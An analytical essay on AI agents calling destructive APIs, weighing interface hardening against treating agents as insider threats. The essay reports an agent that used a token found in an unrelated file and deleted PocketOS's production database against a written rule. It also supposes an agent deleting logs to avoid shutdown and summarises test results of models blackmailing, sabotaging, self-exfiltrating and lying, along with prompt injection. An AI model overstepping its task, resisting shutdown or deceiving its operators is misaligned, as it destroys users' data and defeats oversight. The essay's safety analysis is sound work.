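# When an AI system calls an API: repairing the interface or modelling the caller as a threat

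## What happens when an AI system calls an API

An API (application programming interface) is a set of operations that one program offers to others, such as "delete this volume" or "issue this refund". The caller is the person or program that sends the request. For decades, callers were people typing commands or scripts that people had written. They now include AI agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them choose and carry out actions through tools and APIs. In June 2026, De Arkland wrote in *State of Railway* that tens of thousands of users a week were managing their servers at the cloud company Railway through agents alone.

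An AI agent can use some APIs to delete data, move money or run code, and analysts disagree about what to fix when such a call does harm. Some say the API was dangerous for any caller and needs repair. Others say an AI agent is a new kind of caller, which security analysts should treat as a possible insider or adversary. A third approach is to enforce limits in a layer between the model and the API. All three positions can draw on an accident at a small software company in the spring of 2026, which both the company and its hosting provider wrote about at length.

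### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS stored its data with Railway. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post published the next day by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, is the fullest account. Crane places the deletion on a Friday, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also gives 24 April. Another date linked to the case, 27 April, is that of Crane's message about the recovery.

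The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system on which developers try things out. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's word for a persistent disk. This required a token, a secret string that proves a request is authorised, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request to Railway's API, with the token in the header and the instruction `volumeDelete` and a volume's ID in the body. That volume held the production data. The deletion took nine seconds, by Crane's count.

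Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The reply listed the rules it had broken, including an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asks, and attributed the deletion to a guess that the call would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of such details. This seems right, because a model's explanation of its action is new text written afterwards and may not match what produced the action. The command itself is better supported, since Crane and Railway print the same one. It contains a token and a volume ID, but no statement of what kind of caller sent it.

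If someone had deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their servers, they could have reversed the deletion. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, described the procedure before the accident. The server checks that the user is an administrator and requires a second login factor if the account has one. It then records a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators. If anyone cancels before then, the volume comes back. Otherwise, another process destroys the data. But the delay was optional, and the code Abdelwahab shows deletes immediately when a request doesn't specify it.

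Railway applied no delay to `volumeDelete` calls made over the API. In mid-April its guide, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, carried the warning that the operation "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". On 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS's loss, another customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* using the same call to clear a conflict between two volumes and picking the one with the production data. A Railway employee answered that the API deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. A person appears to have chosen the volume, since the post mentions no AI agent, though that does not rule one out.

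Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume, and its *Backups* page lists as a caveat that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Crane wrote that the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. On the Saturday, renters arrived at counters where staff had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover anything more.

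On 27 April Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had sent word that the data had been recovered, and the restored data appeared to be complete (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's own account, adds that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up any, and that the API call had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. It does not specify which copy the data came from. So the customer could see no way to recover the data, but Railway could restore it. It is unclear whether a customer with a smaller audience would have got the same help, and the employee who answered the post of 13 April offered none.

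Railway changed the API within a week. *Changelog #0288*, of 1 May, announced that volume deletions over the API now wait 48 hours, so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" cannot destroy data in one request. The company also delayed the deletion of backups, and Abdelwahab promised to review the screen where customers create tokens. The delay works, but it can confuse customers. In August, according to *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer called meirelon kept repeating a deletion because the API reported success while the volume stayed in the list.

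The problem with backups is less fully resolved. A few days after the accident, Railway promised to separate backups from volumes so that one deletion could not destroy both, in a reply to document8n in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*. In December 2026, the documentation still included the caveat about wiping a volume. According to the October version of Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* guide, only off-site copies survive the deletion of a volume or a project.

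These repairs protect only Railway's customers. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. In October, Tom's Hardware published *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, about an agent with access to a production server.

### Did a narrower token exist?

Crane and Railway agree on the request and its effect. They disagree most about the token's scope, meaning which operations it allowed and on which resources. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses under which its services appear. Crane writes that nobody at PocketOS knew it could also delete volumes, and that Railway's token screen gave no warning. Crane also writes that Railway had no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so "every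 token is effectively root", the account with full control of a Unix machine. Abdelwahab answers that PocketOS had used an account-wide token, the broadest on offer. "The right scope existed," Abdelwahab writes, but the easiest path led to a token with more access than the work required.

Railway's documentation supports part of each claim. In January 2026, Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens, which work only in one environment of one project. Crane was therefore wrong that customers could not limit a token by environment, and a project token made for staging could not have reached the production volume. However, none of the token types on that page could be limited by operation, so a customer could not create a token that could only edit domains.

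That was still true in December 2026. Railway's *Public API* page lists account, workspace and project tokens, each defined by the places it can reach. The partial exception is OAuth, in which a user approves a list of permissions for an outside application. Railway (2026) introduced OAuth in January for platforms that connect to its service, and by August users could grant an application viewer, member or admin access to chosen projects. OAuth was not the obvious choice for someone who wanted a token for a command-line task.

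A project token also may not have been enough for the job PocketOS needed to do. In *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain*, seanbnu, another customer who worked through Cursor, found that the command for attaching a custom domain failed while most others succeeded. Another user replied that project tokens cannot attach custom domains because that takes account-level permission, but no Railway employee confirmed this in the thread. If the reply is correct, the narrow token that would have protected PocketOS could not have done this job, and "the right scope existed" is true only of other tasks. A workspace token would have been only slightly narrower than an account token. It would have given access to any production volume in the workspace, and Railway's *Access groups* page advises customers to treat such a token as equal to administrator access.

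Customers had been having this problem for years. Around 2024 pascal, in *API key with restricted scope?*, asked for a token limited to one project, could not get a project token to work, and was twice advised to use an account token. Pascal eventually found that project tokens needed a different, undocumented header. In *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun asked for a read-only token and was told that tokens inherit their owner's access. Some months later another customer joined that thread to ask for the same thing, for peace of mind when using AI agents. About a month after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's roadmap, *Where Railway is, and where it's going (Summer 2026)* (Saraceno, 2026), listed "scoped API tokens" among the long-requested details that Railway was still working on. "Effectively root" is an overstatement, but the evidence supports Crane's underlying complaint better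 than Railway's reply.

They differ on the remedy too. Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email. Railway still lets authenticated requests run without confirmation, but made the result reversible. Deployment scripts rely on requests running this way, because there is usually nobody at the keyboard to confirm them.

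Crane blames both Cursor and Railway and finds Railway's failures arguably worse. Abdelwahab accepts that the API needed changing but says the agent bypassed existing protections through a "legacy endpoint". The term "legacy" is questionable, because Railway's public guide was describing the operation ten days before the accident. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### What the security terms mean here

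A threat model describes what could go wrong in a system, who or what could cause it, and by what means. It can start from the API, where anyone who holds a valid token may send any request the token permits, by design or by accident. A caller-based threat model starts from what a particular kind of caller may want, know and do. Abdelwahab sketches one without using the term. According to the post, agents move faster than people and take more turns, and their interpretation of the task can drift. They often miss the difference between production and staging, and after an error they tend to keep going where a person would stop and ask for help. These are a hosting company's impressions of its customers' agents, without measurements, but they show what a caller-based analysis would contain. For PocketOS, the analysis could also have included a coding agent's ability to read files all over a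 developer's machine, including the ones with tokens in them.

Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. The PocketOS token violated it by a wide margin, and so did a credential inside Railway itself some months later. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an intruder in October 2026 partly broke out of the isolated space where Railway builds customers' software and read a credential belonging to the build servers. Railway meant that credential only for completing builds, but an internal scheduling service accepted it as proof of a trusted client. Through that service, the intruder read stored records of other customers' builds, including secrets. By the end of the attack, the intruder had obtained secrets from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces. The caller here was an intruder rather than a confused agent, but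 an overbroad token is as useful to one as to the other, because whoever holds a token can use it.

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that one failure does not decide the outcome. PocketOS nominally had written rules for the agent, a staging environment separate from production, and backups. One request got through all three. The model could read the rules and still break them, the token worked in both environments, and deleting the volume also deleted the recent backups. At least for this call, the safeguards were not independent, though they had appeared to be. That left only whatever Railway held outside the customer's reach.

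### Four ways an AI caller does harm

An agent could send the same `volumeDelete` request for different reasons. It may make a mistake, such as sending the wrong ID when its operator asks it to delete a test volume. It may do more than its operator asked in order to finish a task, such as removing a disk that seems to be in the way of repairing a login. An attacker may steer it through prompt injection, by placing an instruction in a web page, bug report or file that the model reads and follows as though the operator had written it. Or the agent may pursue a goal that its operator does not share. Hypothetically, it might delete a volume because the logs on it would lead the operator to shut the agent down.

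The PocketOS deletion is mainly a case of an agent exceeding its task. Nobody had asked it to delete anything or given it the token for this work. Abdelwahab and Crane agree on this, and both describe an agent that thought deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Judging by its later explanation, the agent also seems to have believed, wrongly, that the volume belonged only to staging. It deleted a volume because it overreached, and the deletion hit production because of the mistaken belief. Had the belief been true, the agent would still have gone beyond its instructions with a token it had found along the way, but PocketOS would have lost only a test disk and the incident would not have become widely known. The customer of 13 April also made a mistake but did not overreach, since they were entitled to delete a volume and chose the wrong one.

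Neither Crane nor Railway reports any planted text, and nothing in their accounts suggests that the agent had a goal at odds with its operator's. It was trying to finish its assigned work. The case is therefore good evidence about outdated defaults and software that acts too readily, but it has little bearing on a caller looking for a way around the safeguards. The October intruder was looking for one, apparently with AI agents, since Cooper and colleagues describe a contest of "agent speed" against models with their refusals removed. But those agents were doing what their operator wanted, so their use counts as ordinary crime and falls outside the four cases here.

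These differences are mostly absent from the request that reaches the API. In April, Railway's API received a valid token and a volume ID, and Abdelwahab notes that it treated the request as it would have treated one from a deployment script. It could not distinguish a mistaken agent from a hijacked one, or either from the account's owner.

The same operation on the same resource, with the same valid token, can be requested by a person, a script, an agent that errs, or an agent under an attacker's influence. The 48-hour delay looks right for all of them, and it would have let both of April's customers undo their losses. It is less obvious that an API should refuse an agent a deletion that it would allow the account's owner, or that an operator should bar an agent from files that a human colleague may read. Which safeguards should depend on who is calling?

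## The case for repairing the interface whoever calls it

One view is that the people who run an API should practise interface hardening, which means finding the operations that can do serious damage in a single request, changing them so that they no longer can, and applying the change to every caller. Abdelwahab took this view of human mistakes before the PocketOS deletion, writing that wiping out production by accident "isn't a skill issue" and that the tools are to blame.

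The argument rests on four claims. First, a call does the same damage whoever makes it. Second, mistaken staff, faulty scripts and thieves with a stolen token can all reach the same flaw. Third, one repair covers all of them, along with callers nobody has thought of yet. Fourth, engineers can test a repair but not a caller's intentions. All four are roughly right, though the third is overstated.

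### A call does the same damage whoever makes it

On 5 April 2022 a script at the software company Atlassian deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes. According to Atlassian (2022), engineers wanted to remove an obsolete app from those sites. The team requesting the deletion supplied the IDs of whole sites instead of the IDs of the app. The API accepted both kinds of ID and deleted whatever they referred to, without a warning. It would have deleted the same sites if an AI agent had sent the list.

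The obvious objection is that damage per call is only part of the harm. Suppose callers send N dangerous requests a year, a fraction p of them are mistakes or attacks, and each bad one causes a loss of L. The expected yearly loss is N × p × L, and the claim concerns only L. An agent may raise N because it works faster than a person, and may raise p if it misreads its tasks more often. It may also raise L a little by carrying on after an error, and several calls that are harmless individually can do damage together.

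Defenders of repair can answer that L multiplies everything else. If a wrong deletion causes an hour's inconvenience instead of destroying a company's records, it matters much less who sends more of them. This argument holds for repairs that bring L close to zero. If a repair only halves L, its benefit disappears once agents double the number of bad requests, so anyone relying on a partial repair still needs to know something about the callers.

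### Staff, scripts and thieves reach the same flaw

The best-known human precedent comes from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. On the morning of 28 February 2017, a member of the team behind S3, its file-storage service, was investigating a slow billing system. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), this person followed an established playbook and ran a command at 9:37 to take a few servers out of service, but got one of the inputs wrong. The command removed more servers than intended, including servers that supported two other subsystems, which tracked where every stored object was and allocated space for new ones. Both subsystems needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 was back to normal at 1:54 in the afternoon.

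The person was authorised and used the right command for the job. AWS changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. It also began auditing its other operational tools for similar checks. The statement contains no measure aimed at the person who typed the command.

Thieves use the same operations on purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Actor Deletes Data and Backups Post-Exfiltration on Azure* describes how a group called Storm-0501 abused the Owner role in a victim's account on Microsoft's cloud. The group copied the data out, then mass-deleted what was left to prevent the victim from restoring it.

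A sceptic can accept all this and still reply that being able to reach a flaw is different from triggering it. If people with the same access almost never cause the damage and agents often do, then the caller is what changed. Amazon and the Financial Times have been arguing about such a case.

### The Kiro disruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported on the interruption in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to the summary in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers using them,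 and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. Employees described another outage involving a different Amazon AI tool.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could happen with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It added that the event affected one service in one region, that no customer had asked about it, and that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) also quotes the company as saying it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

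The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In both, an AI tool was working under a role with too much access, and they differ on which of those facts to call the cause. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Any tool could plausibly have done the same under that role. Calling the AI tool's involvement a "coincidence" is a much stronger claim. It would be true only if a person or an ordinary script with that role had been about as likely to delete a working environment, and Amazon has published nothing to show that. According to The Decoder, the company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. Amazon also sells Kiro and, as Engadget reports, set a target of 80% weekly use among its own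 staff, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that clears the tool.

Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access. This fits both Amazon's own account, since a second reader can catch any engineer's mistake, and the Financial Times's account, which included the missing approval. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

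Outages on Amazon's shopping site led to a similar dispute in March. Amazon said that AI tools were involved in only one of them, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It said that AI did not cause that outage and that its own systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". But Fortune (2026) cites press reports that an internal document had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

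None of this shows whether agents cause such accidents more often than people do. The interface is worth repairing either way, because the S3 and Atlassian outages did enough damage to justify changing the tools before anyone had a coding agent. The caller may still matter, though Amazon's wording implies otherwise.

### One repair covers every caller

Before May 2026, Railway's safeguards in effect depended on who was calling. A 48-hour delay protected people using the dashboard, but Railway treated a script's API request as deliberate. In April, this left first antjanlaban and then PocketOS unprotected. Railway's repair was to extend the delay to the API. It had built the delay for misclicks, and the delay works on agents without relying on any information about them. This is the best evidence that a repair can cover callers its designers did not foresee.

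The repair covers every caller of one operation, but other operations can destroy the same data. After the PocketOS incident another Railway customer, docrocket-mad (2026), in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for help with data lost through an SQL command that removes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. The volume itself was not deleted, so the 48-hour delay did not apply. Someone replying in the thread called this a "completely different scenario" without the same safeguards. Similarly, where the victim's storage policies blocked deletion, Storm-0501 encrypted the data instead.

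Atlassian responded by widening the repair. It promised "soft deletes" across all its systems, which first mark data as deleted but leave it recoverable. By November 2022 it had also reduced the number of services that could delete anything and was preparing a delay before whole sites are deleted. So the claim holds if "one repair" means one rule applied to every destructive route. Applying that rule takes far more work than changing one call, and somebody has to find all the routes.

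### Engineers can test a repair

An engineer can delete a test volume, wait a day and restore it. If the restore works, it will work for any caller who sends the same request. No comparable test can show what an agent will try next month.

Google built a large system on this idea. *CAPA*, by Liu, Scott and colleagues, reports that at least 58% of outages in Google's data-centre networks since 2018 came from management operations such as upgrades and reconfigurations. Google put a thin layer of services in front of the network's controls to limit the pace of changes, check the network's health and roll some operations back. The aim was to stop depending on every engineer's good intentions, though the engineers were presumably not trying to defeat the system. Over five years, the total duration of incidents fell by 82% relative to the size of the fleet. There was no control group, and the estimate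 that the system could have prevented or mitigated 84% of the relevant past outages came from its own designers. But the system was Google's main investment in reliability over the period, so it probably explains most of the drop.

Tests can miss errors. Atlassian tried its deletion script in a staging environment, but the IDs in question did not exist there, so the test could not reveal the error. A first production run on 30 sites also went well, because those 30 IDs dated from before the mix-up.

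The other half of the claim is also weaker than it sounds, because although developers cannot inspect an agent's intentions, they can run it a thousand times and count how often it deletes the wrong thing. Those counts apply only to one model, one set of instructions and tasks like those in the test, whereas the result of the volume test holds until somebody changes the API. This gives repair a real advantage, though the difference is one of degree.

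### Six repairs, tried on the PocketOS request

Narrow default scopes take effect earliest, because the API checks each request against the token's permissions before doing anything else. A new token permits nothing until its creator names the operations and resources that the job needs. A token that could only edit domains would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent believed about the volume, but Railway did not offer one. Railway now steers agents towards a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. The server issues short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk and asks the user which projects to open. An agent can still misuse any tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab goes too far in concluding from these changes that it cannot "go rogue".

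Delayed deletion accepts the request but postpones its effect, as Railway's dashboard already did before the PocketOS accident. If a step fails, Railway's server clears the deletion date and reports the error, so the data stays in place. With a delay, PocketOS might still have had an outage, but it could have cancelled the deletion that same Friday. Cancelling in time depends on an administrator reading the email that announces the deletion. The code that Abdelwahab published also lets an outside signal either cancel the deletion or override the delay, so the delay gives no protection against a token that can both request a deletion and override the wait.

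A preview splits one request into two. The caller submits a change, the server works out what it would affect, and nothing happens until a second request confirms it. Railway's dashboard already worked this way, collecting changes into a list that the user could review before deploying, but `volumeDelete` bypassed the list. A preview might have stopped the PocketOS deletion. The agent apparently thought the volume belonged only to staging, and a description containing the word "production" would have contradicted that before anything was deleted. But an agent that can request a preview can usually confirm it too, and a hasty one would. Atlassian's engineers had a clearer need for a preview. They expected to delete 883 copies of an app, and a preview showing 883 sites instead would have been hard to miss.

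Quantity limits cap how much callers can change in a given time, or set a floor below which the system may not fall. Google's network layer does both. Before a program changes any equipment, it must submit a request to move traffic off that equipment. The layer checks that the program has permission, that the change would stay within the fleet-wide limit on similar changes under way at once, and that the remaining links can carry the load. If the links can't carry it, the request waits. A rate limit would not have protected PocketOS, which lost its data through a single request affecting one volume. A floor could have, for example a rule against removing the only volume of a running production database.

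The Atlassian timeline shows how a slower pace can limit damage. The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started, when it had deleted about 300 sites, assuming an even pace. Engineers connected the complaint to the script 75 minutes after the start, long after it had finished. If the script had deleted one site a minute, they could have stopped it after about 75 deletions.

With a second approver, the system holds a dangerous request until another authorised person agrees. Google describes one such system, Tool Proxy, which runs administrators' commands for them. The proxy logs the request, checks that the caller belongs to a permitted group, waits for approval from someone in a group of leads, runs the command and returns the result. Servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies, so administrators cannot ordinarily bypass approval. The file that sets the rules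 also contains tests for them, such as a command that the proxy should allow. Google uses such proxies for both human and automated clients. They are part of a wider policy under which production changes go through automation, software checks or audited emergency access. Google's current documentation still lists these three routes. Google estimates that the policy could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated.

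An approver would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, provided that the approver was not the agent and could see that the volume held production data. The second condition matters because a reviewer can miss what a call will affect. Atlassian's script was peer-reviewed, but the reviewers looked at which operation it called and how, and did not check what the IDs referred to.

If backups are under separate authority, no single token can destroy both the data and the copies. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a backup store that is always locked against early deletion and that the owner can share with another account, which can then restore from it. AWS (2025) also lets several authorised people jointly approve access to the copies when an accident or attack has made the owning account inaccessible. Separate authority over backups would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but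 it would have limited the loss to whatever the firm had recorded since the last copy, plus the time needed to restore. That time can be the larger loss. No Atlassian customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some waited up to 14 days to get their sites back, because the company knew how to restore one site but had no process for restoring hundreds.

### How much an undo restores

A delay or a backup helps only if the earlier state can be restored. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the operations agents use into five reversibility classes and suggests a rule for each.

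| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because no outside state changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved copy of the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
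| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Never act without authorisation |

R1 has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the caller must already have the authority to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. According to its documentation in April, `volumeDelete` was R4. Railway's off-site copies made it R3 in practice, since only Railway could use them. With the 48-hour delay, it is close to R1 until the delay ends, at least for a caller who can cancel. The class therefore depends on the API's design, as the case for repair implies. But it also depends on what the caller has permission to restore, so even this scheme requires some knowledge of the caller, though not of the caller's intentions.

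Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, and put 115 of the 203 that change anything in R4. These draft labels are unreliable. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, only 75 ratings matched, and most of the others were higher. The labels did not reduce interruptions either. In a replay of 1,209 ordinary recorded agent runs, a rule that asks for approval from R2 upwards, with an added check on data leaving the system, would have paused the agents 1,904 times, against 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. *POLAR* (2026) replaces fixed classes with a graded score calculated from the relations between operations, and displays an action's cost and side effects before the agent takes it.

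A designer can also build the undo into each tool. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides every tool into three parts. For a command that drops a database, *prepare* first saves the database's structure and all its rows, because the drop destroys the information an undo would need. *Exec* then drops the database, and *reverse* is a script that can rebuild it from the saved copy. The design was meant to let several agents work on one system without spoiling each other's results, but it also suits undoing accidents. Over 71 tasks on a test cluster, all 12 of the tools that changed anything had a working reverse. That is encouraging, but the test system had no customers or outside parties to notice a change. The saved copy also disappears when the agent's session commits its work, so this undo would not help with a mistake that somebody notices the next day.

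Even an undo that works as written can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a colleague add a paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. The colleague's paragraph vanished in all four versions of the test. Merging the two histories kept it, but when both edits touched the same line, the merge left the conflict unresolved. In a database, removing a table the agent had created also erased a row someone had since added, and left the database looking exactly as it had at the start. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of code, the standard undo removed a colleague's later commit and left the agent's in place. A check for later changes prevented the loss in these cases, usually by blocking the undo. These were small, hand-picked tests, so they show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

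Most agent systems have no way to undo their effects on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) distinguishes undoing these effects from reversing a system's own stored facts and from compensating for a half-finished task. It found rollback of any kind to be the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and undoing outside effects rarer still.

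Some operations can't be undone, however the interface is designed. Lyu and colleagues tag outgoing mail and payments as unrecoverable, and their system holds such calls until the agents ahead in the order have finished. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended message to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because the recipient may already have read it. A refund can put a payment in R2, but only if it limits the consequences. It may not, since the recipient may have spent the money and the payer may have missed the rent while short of it.

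An API can still hold a message for ten minutes, cap the size of a transfer or require another person to approve it. These safeguards work only before the operation completes. A transfer of an ordinary amount to the wrong account will pass the cap, and nothing in the request shows that the account is wrong. To catch it, somebody has to ask why this caller is paying that account.

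## The case for treating the AI as a possible insider

An employee with access to a payment system can send an ordinary sum to the wrong account, and employers were dealing with that problem long before they had AI agents. Security specialists call such a person an insider. Those who model the caller as a threat hold that an AI agent with a valid token is in much the same position, and that organisations should apply the measures they already use for staff to it.

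### An insider need not mean any harm

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives national-security agencies' definition of *insider threat* as the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce defines "insider risk" in nearly the same words. The definition requires authorised access and a harmful action but does not mention a motive.

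*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, divides unintentional threats into negligence and accident. Negligent insiders usually know the rules and ignore them. Accidental ones mistype an email address or unknowingly open an infected attachment. Intentional insiders act for personal gain or out of a grievance.

Most ways an AI agent does harm fit these categories without any claim about the model's motives. Sending the wrong volume ID is an accident. The PocketOS agent ran a destructive command despite a written rule against it, which resembles negligence. An agent that follows an instruction planted in a web page resembles an employee who opens a malicious attachment, since in both cases an outsider gets in through an insider's legitimate access. Only an agent pursuing a goal of its own would count as an intentional insider, and even that agent is a poor fit for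 the motives CISA lists, gain and grievance.

The definition is broad because an organisation that waited for proof of intent would usually act too late. When somebody uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account, as Rex Booth, head of security at the identity company SailPoint, points out in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). But a definition that covers both a typing error and espionage gives little guidance on how to respond to either.

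### The Apollo memorandum

The fullest argument for extending the idea to AI came out in June 2026 from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) addresses the US government and focuses on models inside agencies and their contractors. It defines a misaligned model as one whose goals, and therefore actions, depart from what its developers or deployers intended.

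Their first premise is that models now have an insider's access. The US military runs models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff build on the platform may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly uses models to look for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems, so a model may also learn where defences are weak. Such knowledge is relevant because CISA's definition of an insider covers knowledge of an organisation as well as access to it.

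The next premise is that models can act against their deployer's wishes. Pistillo and colleagues list actions models have taken in research tests, including blackmail, sabotage and attempts to copy themselves out of the system they run on, and match each to an offence in existing insider guidance. For example, a model that secretly reported its employer's wrongdoing to outsiders would be committing a leak if the material were classified. Models have also covertly obtained tools they were barred from using and lied about what they had done, which would let an insider do more harm and make that harm harder to find.

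Finally, they argue that existing insider programmes overlook models because most rules refer to "a person" or "personnel". They conclude that the government should adapt its insider measures to models by testing each model in conditions like those of its intended job, monitoring it continuously, and deciding in advance which behaviour will end its access.

The premise about access is the best supported, though some of the details come from press reports. The gap in insider programmes remained after CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, for the first time since 2020. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. Security practitioners told SecureWorld that the guide had omitted a more urgent problem, the AI agents working inside organisations. In April, however, the NSA (2026)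 had joined the Australian cybersecurity centre and others in publishing guidance on adopting such agents. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the gap may make models a greater risk than staff, but this follows only if no other safeguards cover the models.

### How far the comparison holds

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. This is true of the request and the damage, which don't depend on who is calling. But risk also depends on how often the harmful action happens, and evidence that a model can do something does not show that it does so as often as a person. In the memorandum's conclusion, they go further and call the models themselves functionally indistinguishable from human personnel, which the memorandum's evidence does not support at all.

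Insider threats from people and AI agents also have different causes, which affects detection. CISA traces many intentional cases to a missed promotion, a missed bonus or a dismissal, and a manager can watch for the resentment that follows. These causes don't apply to a model. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the insider risk of agents to their autonomy, whereas the traditional threat depends on human motivation and limited attention. Monitoring designed to identify disgruntled staff could therefore miss the risk from an agent, even over several months.

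In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose treating an AI system as an "untrusted insider" to guard against misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. This is a precaution in case training has failed to give the model the right goals. For mistakes, in which the system does not know that harm will follow, they expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well as it does against human mistakes. The company kept to this approach in a later plan that treats agents as potential rogue insiders, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026).

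The narrower version is more convincing. A 48-hour delay handles an accidental deletion without anybody vetting the agent. The PocketOS agent, which broke a rule but apparently misjudged the effect, falls between the two categories. Insider measures are most useful when a model understands that its operator would object and goes ahead anyway, so the strength of the case for them depends on whether models do this.

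### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on what it called agentic misalignment. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes how Anthropic placed models as agents in simulated companies and set the model's goal against the company's changing direction, or threatened the model's autonomy. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, which the model could threaten to reveal.

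Anthropic tested 16 models, and at least some from every developer resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets to competitors, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Fortune (2025) gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

These rates are high partly because of how the tests were designed. The models misbehaved when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals, whereas an agent at work can usually ask for help, report a problem or stop. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in controlled adversarial tests may not appear once a model is deployed. They treat the results as a reason to prepare, and the evidence is strong enough to justify that.

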